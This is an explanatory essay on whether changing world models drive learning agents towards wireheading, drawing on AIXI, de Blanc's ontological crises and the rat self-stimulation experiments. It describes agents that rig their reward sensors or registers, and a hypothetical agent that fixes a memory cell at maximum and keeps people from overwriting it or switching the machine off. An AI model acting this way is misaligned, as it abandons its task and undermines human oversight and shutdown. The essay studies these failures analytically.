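# Does a changing world model push a learning agent towards its own reward signal?

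## What do "reward signal", "world model" and "ontology change" mean?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns how to act from a numerical score called the reward. Each time the agent acts, its surroundings respond and it receives a reward. Designers arrange for the reward to be high when the agent has done what they want, such as winning a game or cleaning a floor. But an agent may find a way to raise the reward directly and leave the floor dirty, which is called wireheading.

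A narrower worry concerns agents that keep learning. As an agent improves its world model, the things its designers had in mind may no longer appear in that model, while the reward signal keeps arriving as before. Some infer that goals directed at the reward signal have an advantage that grows as the agent learns, and that learning agents therefore drift towards wireheading.

### The loop, and AIXI

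*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) describes the usual loop between an agent and its environment. In each cycle, the agent takes an action, such as a limb movement, and the environment returns an observation, perhaps a camera image, together with a reward. The observation and reward form one percept, which is the agent's whole input for that cycle. Rewards can be scarce. A chess program, for example, might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 the rest of the time. The reward signal is the number the agent receives. In a physical machine, that number has to be stored in a piece of memory, called the register.

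To choose well, the agent has to predict which percepts its actions will bring. Its world model is whatever it uses to make these predictions. Most world models use hidden states, such as where the pieces stand or how much dirt lies behind the sofa. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) emphasizes that such a model is separate from the task, so designers can give an agent that has one a new goal without making it relearn how the world works. But the model can also change while the goal stays the same, which is more worrying.

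Much of the theory concerns AIXI, Hutter's mathematical definition of an agent that learns and plans perfectly. No computer could run it. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) still treat it as the best understood upper limit on machine intelligence.

AIXI considers every computer program that takes actions as input and prints percepts as output. Each program is one possible explanation of what the agent has seen. A program of length ℓ bits starts with weight 2^(−ℓ), so short programs count for more: one of 10 bits outweighs one of 13 bits by eight to one. When a program's output conflicts with what actually arrives, AIXI drops it. To choose an action, it looks ahead to a fixed last cycle m, averages over the surviving programs by weight, and picks whatever promises the most total reward. In Hutter's notation, lightly rearranged:

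```
a_k = argmax_{a_k} Σ_{o_k r_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m r_m} [r_k + … + r_m] · w

w = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), over all programs q with U(q, a_1…a_m) = o_1 r_1 … o_m r_m
```

Here a, o and r are actions, observations and rewards, and U is a universal computer that runs program q on the actions. The alternating "max" and Σ (sum) stand for the agent's choices and the environment's responses, in chronological order.

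The square bracket contains only rewards, and every program in the mixture has to print a reward in each cycle. The programs' inner workings may have nothing in common. An ontology is the set of kinds of things and states that a world model represents, and in AIXI, Hutter writes, "any ontology is implicit in these programs". As a result, according to *ontology identification*, an article on the forum LessWrong, there is no general rule for working out how much diamond is in the world a program describes, although anyone can read predicted webcam bits off the program's output.

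### Two ways to score an action

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) reduces the loop to a single action and a single reward, which makes it easy to compare two kinds of agent.

```
Reward agent:   V_RL(a) = Σ_{s,r} B(s|a) · B(r|s) · r

Utility agent:  V_u(a)  = Σ_s B(s|a) · u(s)
```

V is the value of taking action a, and each agent takes the action with the highest value. The letter s stands for a state of the world that might result. B stands for the agent's own beliefs. B(s|a) is the probability it gives to state s if it takes action a, and B(r|s) is the probability it gives to reading reward r in state s. The function u assigns each state a number for how good it is.

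Their example is a chess player that might tamper with its own reward sensor. Suppose it can either play on or spend its time rigging the sensor to always output 1, in which case it loses the game. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| State s | Probability if it plays on | Probability if it rigs | Reward read, r | Utility, u(s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game won, sensor intact | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
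| Game lost, sensor intact | 0.4 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Game lost, sensor rigged | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Playing on is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 to either agent. Rigging is worth 1 to the reward agent and −1 to the utility agent, so the reward agent rigs and the utility agent plays on. Both agents hold the same beliefs. The reward agent isn't mistaken about the board, but the state of the board affects its score only through the reading.

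The utility function u also depends on the world model in a way that the reward r does not, because u takes a state of the model as its argument, while r is a number the agent receives as input. Everitt and Hutter count this as a drawback of utility agents, because designers may find it very hard to write u when the agent's internal states are opaque to them, as in a neural network. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012), which proposed such agents as a solution to wireheading, also requires designers to first write the goal as a specification, which is then matched to structures in whatever model the agent learns. If the agent later discards that model, the matching must be redone.

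The reward agent also depends partly on the model. Its formula contains B(r|s), which links readings to states, so a new set of states needs new links. The agent learns these links as it learns to predict its percepts, because the reward is one of the things it has to predict, but no similar process supplies a new u.

### Ontology change

The standard example comes from de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An agent with a classical model of physics has the goal of keeping some region of space at a particular temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the goal is a function of how atoms move. The agent then replaces its classical model with a quantum one, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. The original goal may therefore not be well-defined in the new ontology, a problem de Blanc calls an ontological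 crisis. The agent has to decide how to score states in the new model before it can plan.

Learning a new fact, even a surprising one, is different from ontology change. Suppose the same agent finds out that someone left a window open and the region is ten degrees colder than it believed. It shifts probability from some arrangements of atoms to others. Every arrangement already had a score, so the agent only has to make a new plan. In de Blanc's terms, the agent was uncertain which state of a model the world was in, whereas ontology change concerns which model is right. He adds that one might want to remove this distinction by using a single large model and giving utilities to only some of its states. The agent would then have to extend those utilities to the other states, which looks like the same problem in another form.

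An agent's ontology can change without changing its predictions. *Natural Latents* (2025) considers agents that assign the same probabilities to a set of observations but explain them with different hidden variables. An ontology change also doesn't require the agent to discover new physics. According to *ontology identification*, the trouble is likely to begin long before any such discovery, when an agent merely finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

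How much a goal loses in an ontology change depends on the concepts its designers used to define it. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), which treats revising a model as a capability separate from predicting with it, mentions the move from Newtonian to relativistic mechanics, which replaced one basic symmetry of the laws with another. Relativity has no absolute simultaneity, so a goal defined in terms of it would have lost its meaning. Restating a goal in the terms of the new ontology is called rebinding, and it is close to trivial for a goal about the number of teacups in a kitchen, which the change would barely have affected.

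### The rat and the pedal

Wireheading takes its name from experiments on rats. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* recounts that James Olds noticed a rat kept returning to the spot where it had received an electrical pulse to the brain, and that the experimenters quickly built an apparatus that let the animal trigger the pulse itself. Olds and Milner (1954) published the result in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*.

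In *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, Olds (1958) describes rats that could step on a pedal to send a current through electrodes in their brains. They got no other reward. With the current off, rats stepped on the pedal about 25 times in the first hour and then five times an hour or less. With a rewarding current, they pressed it at least 200 times an hour from the first hour, and up to 7,000 times an hour when the electrodes were in the most responsive regions. Well-fed rats crossed a grid that shocked their feet to get more of the current, and endured far more pain than hungry rats would for food. Some rats tired of the current, depending on where the electrode was. Those with electrodes in the hypothalamus kept going until they were physically exhausted. One pressed the pedal more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate.

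Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, draws a precise analogy between the rat and a reward-maximising agent with a "delusion box", an imaginary device that lets an agent alter its own input. Both can take an action that raises their reward but does nothing else useful.

Some writers use "wireheading" more broadly than others. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, imagine a cleaning robot that finds the memory address holding its reward and writes in the highest value. Everyone would call that wireheading. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* would keep the word for such direct tampering with the signal, and lists fooling the sensors and changing the reward function as separate failures. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) applies it to any manipulation of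 how rewards are computed or observed, and treats wireheading as one kind of reward hacking. In other kinds, the agent leaves the measurement alone and exploits a poor choice of what to measure. For example, Majha and colleagues mention a program that was meant to race a boat but instead circled one spot to collect a stray reward. The broader sense of wireheading suits the argument about drift, because an agent that cares only about the reward number has no reason to prefer one form of tampering to another.

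### Three relations to reward

AIXI and Everitt and Hutter's reward agent are defined as maximising reward, so r is in their formulas before they learn anything. Such agents cannot drift towards the reward signal, because they aim at it from the start. They can learn better ways of raising it. A chess-playing agent of this kind may switch from playing the game to rigging it without any change of aim, and an outside observer could easily mistake that for drift.

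Other designs leave the agent to infer what the reward stands for. In Everitt and Hutter's own proposal, the agent assigns probabilities to many candidate functions u and treats each reward as evidence about which is the true one. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) analyses an idealised agent that has to make this kind of inference. People send it a large reward to indicate that something in the world is satisfactory. It may conclude that the sending of the reward itself satisfied them, and no observation can refute that. The agent therefore has two rival hypotheses, that reward tracks the reading at its input (the signal hypothesis) or that it tracks some state of the world (the world hypothesis). Cohen, Hutter and Osborne call these the proximal and the distal model. For an agent like this, drift would mean that its belief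 shifts from the world hypothesis to the signal hypothesis.

Reward can also be something that only the training process uses. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent in response to reward, and the agent's aims result from those adjustments. Byrnes, in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, argues that a trained agent that plans ahead generally has a goal, and that this goal is generally not to maximise the reward signal. Language models tuned by reinforcement learning belong here, though Genewein and colleagues regard it as an open question how far that tuning teaches them to make decisions in AIXI's sense. The rats arguably belong here too, because they stepped on the pedal by accident, got the current and came back, without first working out what the pedal would do. Drift in this case would be a change in the agent's aims.

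### The argument in four steps

No single author appears to have made the whole argument. What follows is a reconstruction, with the nearest source for each step.

1. The reward signal stays defined. An agent may replace every kind of thing in its world model and still receive a reward it can read as a number. De Blanc observes that the set of possible percept sequences is one part of an agent's ontology that does not change, and that AIXI's goal relies on this.
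2. Goals about the world may not stay defined. The temperature goal lost its atoms, and a goal about diamond could lose its carbon in the same way. De Blanc and *ontology identification* both make this point, and both treat rebinding as an unsolved problem, which is weaker than calling it impossible.
3. Learners favour what stays defined. An aim that no longer applies to anything cannot rank actions, so aims that still can will take over. This is the only step that turns a difference between goals into a push, and it has the thinnest support. Gillis (2016), in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*, a short essay, comes closest: minds able to survive ontological crises must be open to changes of value, and so are "free to fall into any global attractors" that exist. The attractor Gillis has in mind is keeping as many options open as possible. The essay never mentions a reward signal.
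4. So learning agents drift towards the signal. A goal about the signal would be an attractor, which agents with many different starting goals tend to reach and then tend not to leave. De Blanc does not draw this conclusion. He discusses reward as something a designer might choose in order to sidestep the crisis, and rejects it because the signal is only a proxy for the changes in the world that designers care about.

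## Does a goal about the signal stay well-defined whatever the agent learns?

The first of the four steps looks the safest. It rests on de Blanc's remark that the set of possible percept sequences stays the same when the ontology changes. The strongest form of the claim is that an agent can replace its theory of physics any number of times and still work out how much reward a plan would bring, whether or not it is right about everything else.

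### Why AIXI always has a number to add up

Every program in AIXI's mixture outputs rewards, so AIXI can calculate how much reward a program predicts for a plan without examining how the program works internally. It runs the program with the plan as input and adds up the rewards.

In this invented example, three programs of 10, 11 and 12 bits have survived so far, with weights in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1. Real programs would be far longer. The agent is considering a single plan.

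| Program | What goes on inside | Share of weight | Total reward printed | Amount of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | Simulates atoms | 4/7 | 7 | Countable, for someone who knows which data are carbon atoms |
| 11 bits | Simulates quantum fields | 2/7 | 0 | Needs a different rule |
| 12 bits | Continues patterns in past percepts | 1/7 | 14 | Nothing to count |

The expected reward is 4/7 × 7 + 2/7 × 0 + 1/7 × 14 = 6. The expected amount of diamond can't be calculated this way. Someone who had studied the first program might recognise its carbon atoms and count those bonded to four others, but that rule would be useless on the second program. A program could even predict well by simulating a civilisation whose members try to guess what the agent will see next. Any information about diamond in the agent's own world would then be somewhere in the simulated people's thoughts, where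 it would be hard to find.

AIXI doesn't need to know where its rewards come from. Genewein and colleagues describe it as uncertain about the reward function and the rest of its environment. It considers every computable way reward might depend on what happens. Even if it is badly wrong about where its rewards come from, it still has a number to maximise.

Other goals also stay well-defined whatever the agent learns. Hibbard lets a utility function score the whole history of actions and observations, and treats AIXI's reward as one way of defining such a function. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) develop the idea rigorously in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They replace AIXI's sum of rewards with any continuous function of the history, so the percepts need not include a reward. They mention an agent that seeks knowledge because it wants to be surprised. Another agent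 might want to see as many blue pixels as possible. These goals stay well-defined through every ontology change for the same reason that AIXI's does. If staying well-defined gives a goal an advantage, countless other functions of the input have that advantage too, so something else has to explain why agents would end up pursuing reward in particular.

A goal can also be well-defined and still leave an agent with no best plan. Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment that gives a reward only once, the first time the agent takes a certain action. The reward is 1 − 1/t if that happens at cycle t, so it is 0.5 at cycle 2 and 0.9 at cycle 10. Every history has a definite score, but waiting one more cycle before acting always earns a little more, and never acting earns nothing. They rule out such cases by requiring the function that scores histories to be continuous.

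### Why de Blanc rejects percept goals

De Blanc calls the approach unsatisfactory, even though it avoids the crisis his paper is about. He objects that reward is only a proxy, and he would rather put what people care about directly into the utility function than leave it in an external system that the agent may try to manipulate. He also says that humans and other animals rely only partly on something similar to reinforcement learning.

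None of this counts against the invariance claim. De Blanc accepts that a goal about percepts stays clear, but objects that it is the wrong goal. A cleaning robot that wanted its register to read 1 would have a clear goal even if the floor stayed dirty.

### When the percepts stop

The programs considered so far all keep printing percepts, but a program can also print them for a thousand cycles and then run forever without printing another. AIXI can't exclude these programs in advance because, as Wyeth and Hutter explain, no algorithm can determine which programs always go on predicting. AIXI therefore assigns some probability to hypotheses in which, from some cycle onwards, there is no reward to read.

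Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of the chance that it is about to die. If the surviving programs give the possible next percepts a total probability of 0.9, the remaining 0.1 is the estimated chance that no percept will come. The agent keeps the rewards it received before death and gets none afterwards. They prove that it behaves exactly as if death were a state where the reward is 0 forever, although no part of the agent represents that 0 explicitly.

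This makes the agent's behaviour depend on whether a constant is added to every reward, which normally wouldn't matter. Suppose an agent can either take an action that is certain to end its percepts or carry on for ten cycles at a reward of 0.6 each. Carrying on is worth 6 and dying is worth 0. Now subtract 1 from every reward, so that rewards range from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1. Carrying on is then worth −4 and dying is still worth 0, so the agent chooses to die. If percepts never stopped, the subtraction would make no difference, because every plan would lose the same amount. Martin and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent that already knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards can't be negative and seeks it if they are all negative.

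More learning doesn't fill this gap. Each percept that arrives is evidence against the programs that predicted none, and the agent can never observe the absence of a percept, which would be evidence for them. AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on its actual course therefore shrinks towards zero, whatever the true chance is. It may still believe that some action it has never tried would kill it.

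Wyeth and Hutter question whether a program that stops predicting should count as a prediction of death. It could also be treated as ignorance about what comes next. They use a small example to show that the choice matters. The agent can take action 1, which gives a reward of 1, or action 2, which gives a reward of 2 but has a one-half chance each time of ending the percepts before the reward arrives. The reward at cycle t is multiplied by 2^(−t), so later rewards count less.

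```
Always action 1:                          Σ 1 · 2^(−t)              = 1
Always action 2, missing rewards are 0:   Σ 2 · 2^(−t) · 2^(−t)     = 2/3
Always action 2, missing rewards are 1:   Σ (1 + 2^(−t)) · 2^(−t)   = 4/3
```

In the second line, the end of the percepts counts as death. In the third it counts as ignorance, and the agent assumes the worst reward that could have followed, which is 1 because the environment gives only rewards of 1 or 2. Wyeth and Hutter give the first two values and point out that the third must be higher than the second. It works out to 4/3, which is enough to reverse the agent's choice even though the programs and the rewards they print are the same in both cases.

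The invariance claim has to be qualified, because some hypotheses run out of percepts. A goal about percepts is defined for every hypothesis only once a designer has decided what a history that ends is worth. The gap is small, since one such rule covers every program, whatever its ontology, whereas a goal about diamond would need a new rule for each kind of program.

### Fixed alphabets

A more serious condition is that the set of possible percepts must stay the same. In de Blanc's models, the agent receives symbols from one alphabet and sends symbols from another. He assumes that both alphabets are fixed properties of the agent's embodiment and sets aside models with different ones. He leaves to others the question of what to do when the agent's sensors or motors are replaced. Hutter's definition of AIXI likewise begins by fixing a finite set of possible actions and perceptions. Both authors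 assume that the possible percepts stay the same, rather than deriving this from the way agents learn.

Suppose a machine stores its reward in an 8-bit register, which holds whole numbers from 0 to 255, and then moves to a 16-bit register, which goes up to 65,535. If the old values carry over unchanged, the old maximum reward is less than half a percent of the new maximum. If the machine multiplies them by 257, the old maximum becomes the new one. An engineer could easily choose between these rules, but an agent that upgraded its own hardware would have to choose alone. This is a small rebinding problem, and it affects the reward number itself, which was supposed never to need rebinding.

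AIXI never faces this problem because it isn't part of the world it acts on. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen, presses buttons and doesn't think the game is running his mind. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the same comparison. Alexei plays a game through clear input and output channels, while Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change, is made of the same parts as everything else in it, and has no well-defined channels. If that world is large enough to contain copies of her, the copies remove any clear channels she had left.

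Suppose an agent knows that its operators will copy it onto two machines tomorrow. One machine's reward register will read 1 and the other's will read 0. After the split, each copy can call the number in its own register "my reward". Before the split, the agent has no single future percept sequence, even though both registers will work perfectly. It has to decide whether to add the two numbers, average them or count only one, and nothing in its experience so far settles which is right.

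Theorists have tried putting AIXI-like agents inside their environments to varying degrees. The most extreme version that Wyeth and Hutter discuss is due to Orseau and Ring, whose agent is just a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the world, with no obvious boundary for a percept to cross. Wyeth and Hutter think this version captures all the problems of being embedded, but they doubt that a model with so few assumptions makes a useful theory of intelligence.

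They study a milder change, in which the agent predicts its actions and percepts together as one sequence. In a very simple environment, where the reward equals the action (0 or 1), they prove that the agent's predictor never settles on this rule for some sequences of actions. But an adversary has to choose those sequences, and the agent might never produce them on its own. A standard correction to the probabilities also lets the predictor learn any deterministic environment. Still, the example shows that an agent may fail to learn how to get a reward even when that reward is completely well-defined.

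Designers usually assume that the feedback channel is secure. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) points out that the standard mathematical description of reinforcement learning makes this assumption, as do simulated environments built to match it. The paper introduces a test platform that drops the assumption, because a deployed agent may be able to corrupt the human supervisor or code that produces its feedback. A physical feedback process is also something for the agent's world model to describe, and the agent may describe it in more than one way.

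### Two readings of "the signal"

"The reward signal" can mean an input in the agent's architecture, where the decision rule maximises whatever number arrives at that input. It can also mean something the agent represents in its world model, such as a camera reading, the voltage on a wire or the contents of a memory cell.

On the slot reading, the goal is invariant by construction. The phrase "whatever arrives at my reward input" always refers to some number, but the physical source of that number can change completely, just as "here" always refers to some place but not always the same one. Hutter imagines a robot controlled by AIXI and suggests making its reward some combination of battery level, the condition of its body and marks from a teacher. A designer could change that combination without changing AIXI's formula.

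On the other reading, the agent has to find the signal in its world model, which may contain several candidates. Michael Cohen, who with two co-authors distinguished the proximal from the distal model, gives an example in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He imagines a camera that reads a number off a box and passes it to the agent's computer. The agent might conclude that reward is the number on the box, the number the camera sees or the number that goes down the wire after processing. He says one could think of "a whole class" of these.

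His hosts ask whether an agent clever enough to secure its camera would simply alter its own code. Cohen answers that it wouldn't if it had settled on the hypothesis that reward is the number the camera records, because changing the code wouldn't raise that number. But he accepts that there could be a hypothesis on which reward is the value in a certain memory cell. On that hypothesis, fixing the cell at its maximum would be an excellent plan, as long as the agent also kept people from overwriting the cell or switching the machine off. One host then asks whether the agent could erase its memory of every time it missed out on a full reward. Cohen doesn't think this would be a good plan on any hypothesis consistent with the agent's past.

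These candidates produce the same numbers in ordinary operation, but they call for different plans. An agent that cares about the camera reading will protect the camera, while one that cares about the memory cell can neglect it. The question about erased memories raises a further ambiguity, because the goal could refer to the percepts that actually arrived or to the agent's record of them. These always match for AIXI, which has a perfect memory of its whole history, but they can differ in a physical machine.

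None of this is an ontological crisis for AIXI. The camera, the wire and the cell are rival hypotheses that each predict rewards, and AIXI averages over them as usual. Cohen takes much the same view later in the interview, when he describes reward as just the observation that the agent's algorithm treats as evidence about its goal. He also thinks that "the agent believes reward comes from winning at chess" and "the agent just wants to win at chess" describe the same thing, provided the agent is fully convinced. That may be true of how the agent plays, but the two descriptions would differ if its concept of chess broke down. An agent that only believed reward came from winning could go back to its slot and look for a better hypothesis, while one that just wanted to win would have no signal to go back to.

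Unlike AIXI, an agent that attaches value directly to an object in its model may have to reinterpret its goal when the model changes. Suppose it values "a high number in register 7", and the operators then move it to a machine where the reward is spread across many chips, or where the contents of register 7 are copied elsewhere before anything uses them. The agent has to decide what in the new machine corresponds to the thing it valued. This is the same kind of question as whether a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons, but it concerns the agent's own hardware.

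Some current systems already have to represent their goal in this way. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes an agent for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made up of unfamiliar games. The agent knows from the start which actions it can take, but not what they do. It has to work out what kinds of objects the game contains, how they behave and what it is supposed to achieve. It keeps a list of candidate goals in ordinary language, with open questions about them, and writes a model of the reward as a Python program. The agent can revise both its ontology and its goal, while the action interface stays fixed. If it wrote its reward program in terms of keys and doors, for example, and then decided that the keys were really switches, it would presumably have to rewrite that program too.

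Happiness offers a speculative human comparison, since it is about the nearest thing to a reward signal that people can name in themselves. Some people suspect that the concept of happiness would not make much sense to someone who completely understood how minds work, and they point to the Buddhist view of happiness as an illusion. If they are right, a person who lived for happiness could have an ontological crisis even though their goal was about something inside their own head. There are two natural replies. One is that whatever mechanism makes people feel good keeps working regardless of their theories about it. The other is that happiness may remain a useful part of everyday descriptions of people, however strange the detailed account turns out to be. Only the first reply identifies something immune to learning, because it is about a slot, whereas the second is about a concept.

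### A built-in goal or a learnable one

No author seems to have put it this way, but the two readings create a dilemma for the argument about drift.

If the reward signal is a slot in the agent's decision rule, a goal about it never needs rebinding, but the designers built that goal in, so the agent has nothing to drift towards. An agent whose aims came out of training, or attach to things in its model, could in principle come to care about the reward signal. It would do so through a representation of the signal, which can become outdated, as its representation of diamond can. The claim that the goal never needs rebinding is therefore true of a built-in goal, and doesn't show that an agent would drift towards a learned one.

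The dilemma has an exception. Suppose an agent receives its reward as an input, and training happens to give it an aim that depends directly on that input rather than on the world model. Changes to the world model would leave this aim intact, so it would be both learned and very nearly invariant. The aim would still depend on the input carrying the same information in the same format, so a hardware change could disrupt it even if a revision to the agent's model of physics could not. The exception doesn't apply when only the training process uses the reward, because the agent then has no reward input for an aim to depend on.

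### Easier to find again

Defenders of the argument can best reply by dropping the claim of strict invariance and making a comparative one. A learned goal about the signal may need rebinding after an ontology change, but because the signal is close by and the agent observes it all the time, it should be easier to find again than something remote, such as the amount of diamond on another planet.

A small experiment by de Blanc gives this some support. His agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions, then discovers that there are five. It can sense whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between, and its goal is to stand at the right end. De Blanc ran a program that looks for the best match between the states of the two models. In the best of ten runs, each end of the new corridor matched the same end of the old one with certainty. The positions in between, which all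 look the same to the agent, matched less clearly. The middle one of the five matched two old positions with a probability of about one half each. When translated into the old model and back, it came out as itself only 28% of the time, while both ends always did.

So a state with its own sensor reading carried over exactly, while states that shared a reading became blurred. A reward register that the agent reads in every cycle would seem to carry over exactly, as the ends of the corridor did. But this is a toy example with only nine states, and because its alphabet is fixed, it doesn't show what happens when the sensors change. It also supports goals about the world as much as goals about the signal, since standing at the right end of a corridor is a state of the world, and it survived because the agent could reliably recognise it.

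Constant observation also doesn't settle what counts as "the signal". Suppose an agent has seen a million rewards, and the camera, the wire and the memory cell agreed every time. The agent has a lot of evidence about how large its rewards tend to be, but none about which of the three is the signal, because each predicted every observation equally well. By Bayes' rule, the odds between them are the same as before the first reward arrived. Only an unusual event, such as a cut wire or a hardware change, can separate them, and that is when the agent would need to know which one is the signal. A goal about diamond has similar problems, such as whether an atom with two extra neutrons still counts as carbon, but being close to the signal doesn't remove the ambiguity about what the signal is.

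Besides nearness, being defined in high-level terms can help a goal survive a change in the agent's world model. *Embedded Agency* observes that everything people value seems to exist only in high-level models of the world, the kind that contain tables and chairs, and that this is why people can keep their values when their theory of physics changes. An agent that wants teacups in the kitchen might keep its goal through such a change more easily than one that wants a particular voltage on a particular wire. A goal about the signal probably stays well-defined more easily than one about diamond in a distant galaxy, but it may have no advantage over one about teacups.

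## Can a goal about the world survive a change of ontology?

The second step of the argument is that goals about the world may stop being well-defined when an agent's ontology changes. De Blanc spends most of his paper trying to solve this problem, and his method works on the one case he tests.

### Translating a goal

De Blanc starts with an agent that has a utility function U on the states of its old model and now believes a new model. He looks for a map φ from new states to old ones, so that the agent can give each new state the utility of the old state it corresponds to. This produces a new utility function, U∘φ. The map is stochastic, so it can match a new state to one old state with probability 0.7 and to another with probability 0.3. The new state's utility is then the average of the two old states' utilities, weighted by those probabilities.

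To choose among the many possible maps, de Blanc requires that the names of the states make no difference, and that if the two models have nearly the same structure, φ should pair up the states that play the same role. He turns this into a number with the help of a second map, φ⁻¹, which goes from old states to new ones. Take a state of the new model, translate it into the old model, let the old model predict the effect of an action, and translate the result back. The outcome should agree with what the new model predicts directly. The translated state should also give the same sensor readings. De Blanc applies both tests in both directions and adds up the disagreements, which gives (lightly tidied):

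```
Σ_x D(T1^x ‖ φ⁻¹ T0^x φ) + D(A1 ‖ A0 φ)  +  Σ_x D(T0^x ‖ φ T1^x φ⁻¹) + D(A0 ‖ A1 φ⁻¹)
```

T0^x and T1^x hold the old and new models' probabilities for the next state after action x. A0 and A1 hold the probabilities of each sensor reading in each state. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. It is zero only when the two sets are identical. A simple program starts from random maps and keeps making small changes that lower the total. It can get stuck on a mediocre map, so de Blanc needed ten runs. He calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

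### Three goals in a longer corridor

This is the best map de Blanc's program found for the corridor that turned out to have five cells instead of four:

| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

To translate a goal, we multiply each row by the utility of its old cell, then add up each column. De Blanc does this only for the goal of standing at the right end. The other two results below are new calculations from his map.

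| Goal | Utilities of the four old cells | Utilities of the five new cells |
|---|---|---|
| Stand at the right end | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Stand in the second cell | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0 |
| Get as far right as possible | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 1.495, 2, 3 |

The goal of reaching the right end carries over exactly, because that end has its own sensor reading in both models. The motors also help, since moving right enough times leads to that end in either corridor.

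In the new corridor, the second-cell goal gives some value to two cells, cell 2 and cell 3. The old second cell was both one step from the left end and two steps from the right end, so the agent never had a reason to choose between those descriptions. No cell in the new corridor fits both, since cell 2 is one step from the left end and cell 3 is two steps from the right end. The goal remains usable, because new cell 2 still scores highest and the agent would go there. But the agent would now prefer a guaranteed place in cell 3, worth 0.503, to a gamble worth 0.5 that gives it even odds of cell 2 or a worthless cell.

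Under the goal of getting as far right as possible, positions keep their order, but their values are no longer evenly spaced. A step next to either end is worth 1, while each step in the middle is worth about half as much.

No map could have been perfect, because a four-cell corridor can't fully imitate a five-cell one. In the new model, an agent that moves right from cell 3 arrives in cell 4. Mapping the same move to the old model and back gives the agent a 36% probability of arriving in cell 4 and about a 50% probability of arriving in cell 5.

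Even an error-free map from the new ontology to the old one can leave out something the designers want. Suppose an agent wants to get as far as it can along a line of ten positions, and then finds that each position contains ten smaller ones. The obvious map sends each small position to the large one that contains it. Under that map, positions 91 to 100 all have the same utility, so the agent may stop at 91. Its designers would probably want it to continue to 100, but that preference is in neither the old utility function nor the map. They would have to add it, perhaps as a general rule that neighbouring states should have similar utilities.

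### Fixed percepts help both kinds of goal

In the corridor, the fixed percepts that protect a goal about the signal also let a goal about the world survive the change of ontology. Fixed percepts therefore favour the signal only over world goals that they track poorly, such as standing in the second cell.

*Natural Latents* proves a more general result about when a concept must carry over. Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable things, such as measurements of two separate parts of a tank of gas. Each agent has a hidden variable that fully explains why the measurements are related. The paper proves that Alice can be sure of calculating her variable from Bob's, whatever his is, exactly when she could work hers out from either measurement alone.

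If each measurement reveals Alice's variable, then the two measurements share that information. Bob's hidden variable has to explain everything they share, so it must contain that information too. Conversely, Bob might use the first measurement as his hidden variable, and his model would then lack anything Alice couldn't work out from that measurement.

Temperature comes close to meeting the condition. Each part of the gas gives nearly the same estimate of it, and once the temperature is known, the details of one part reveal almost nothing about the details of the other. The theorem tolerates small errors of this kind. Keeping a region at a certain temperature was de Blanc's example of a goal that quantum physics might leave undefined. But if the quantum model makes the same predictions about the two parts of the gas and explains how they are related, temperature can be recovered from it,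 whether or not it includes atoms.

The guarantee doesn't apply to the many pairs of observations that have no variable of this kind. The theorem also shows only that a translation exists, so the agent still has to find it. It doesn't help with goals about things the agent can't observe, such as diamond in a distant galaxy. But the two agents need to agree only about the two observations, so the guarantee can still hold when a new theory makes different predictions about other things.

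### How goals about the world fail

A thought experiment about an agent called AIXI-atomic shows what can happen when an agent keeps its old ontology. The agent is a version of AIXI whose hypotheses are all simulated universes of classical atoms, as physicists might have imagined them in 1900. Its utility function counts carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Each simulated universe contains the agent's computer, and a fixed rule converts the simulated light that reaches the computer's webcam into predicted webcam data.

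Suppose someone runs this agent in the real universe, where atoms have nuclei and obey quantum mechanics. Experimental results soon conflict with every simple hypothesis about a universe of classical atoms. The agent can't conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with electrons around it, because none of its hypotheses contain nuclei as basic things. The simplest hypothesis left is that it lives in a universe with a gigantic computer, made of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls the webcam. The agent then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the supposed universe that contains this computer, and it is hard to guess what it would do as a result.

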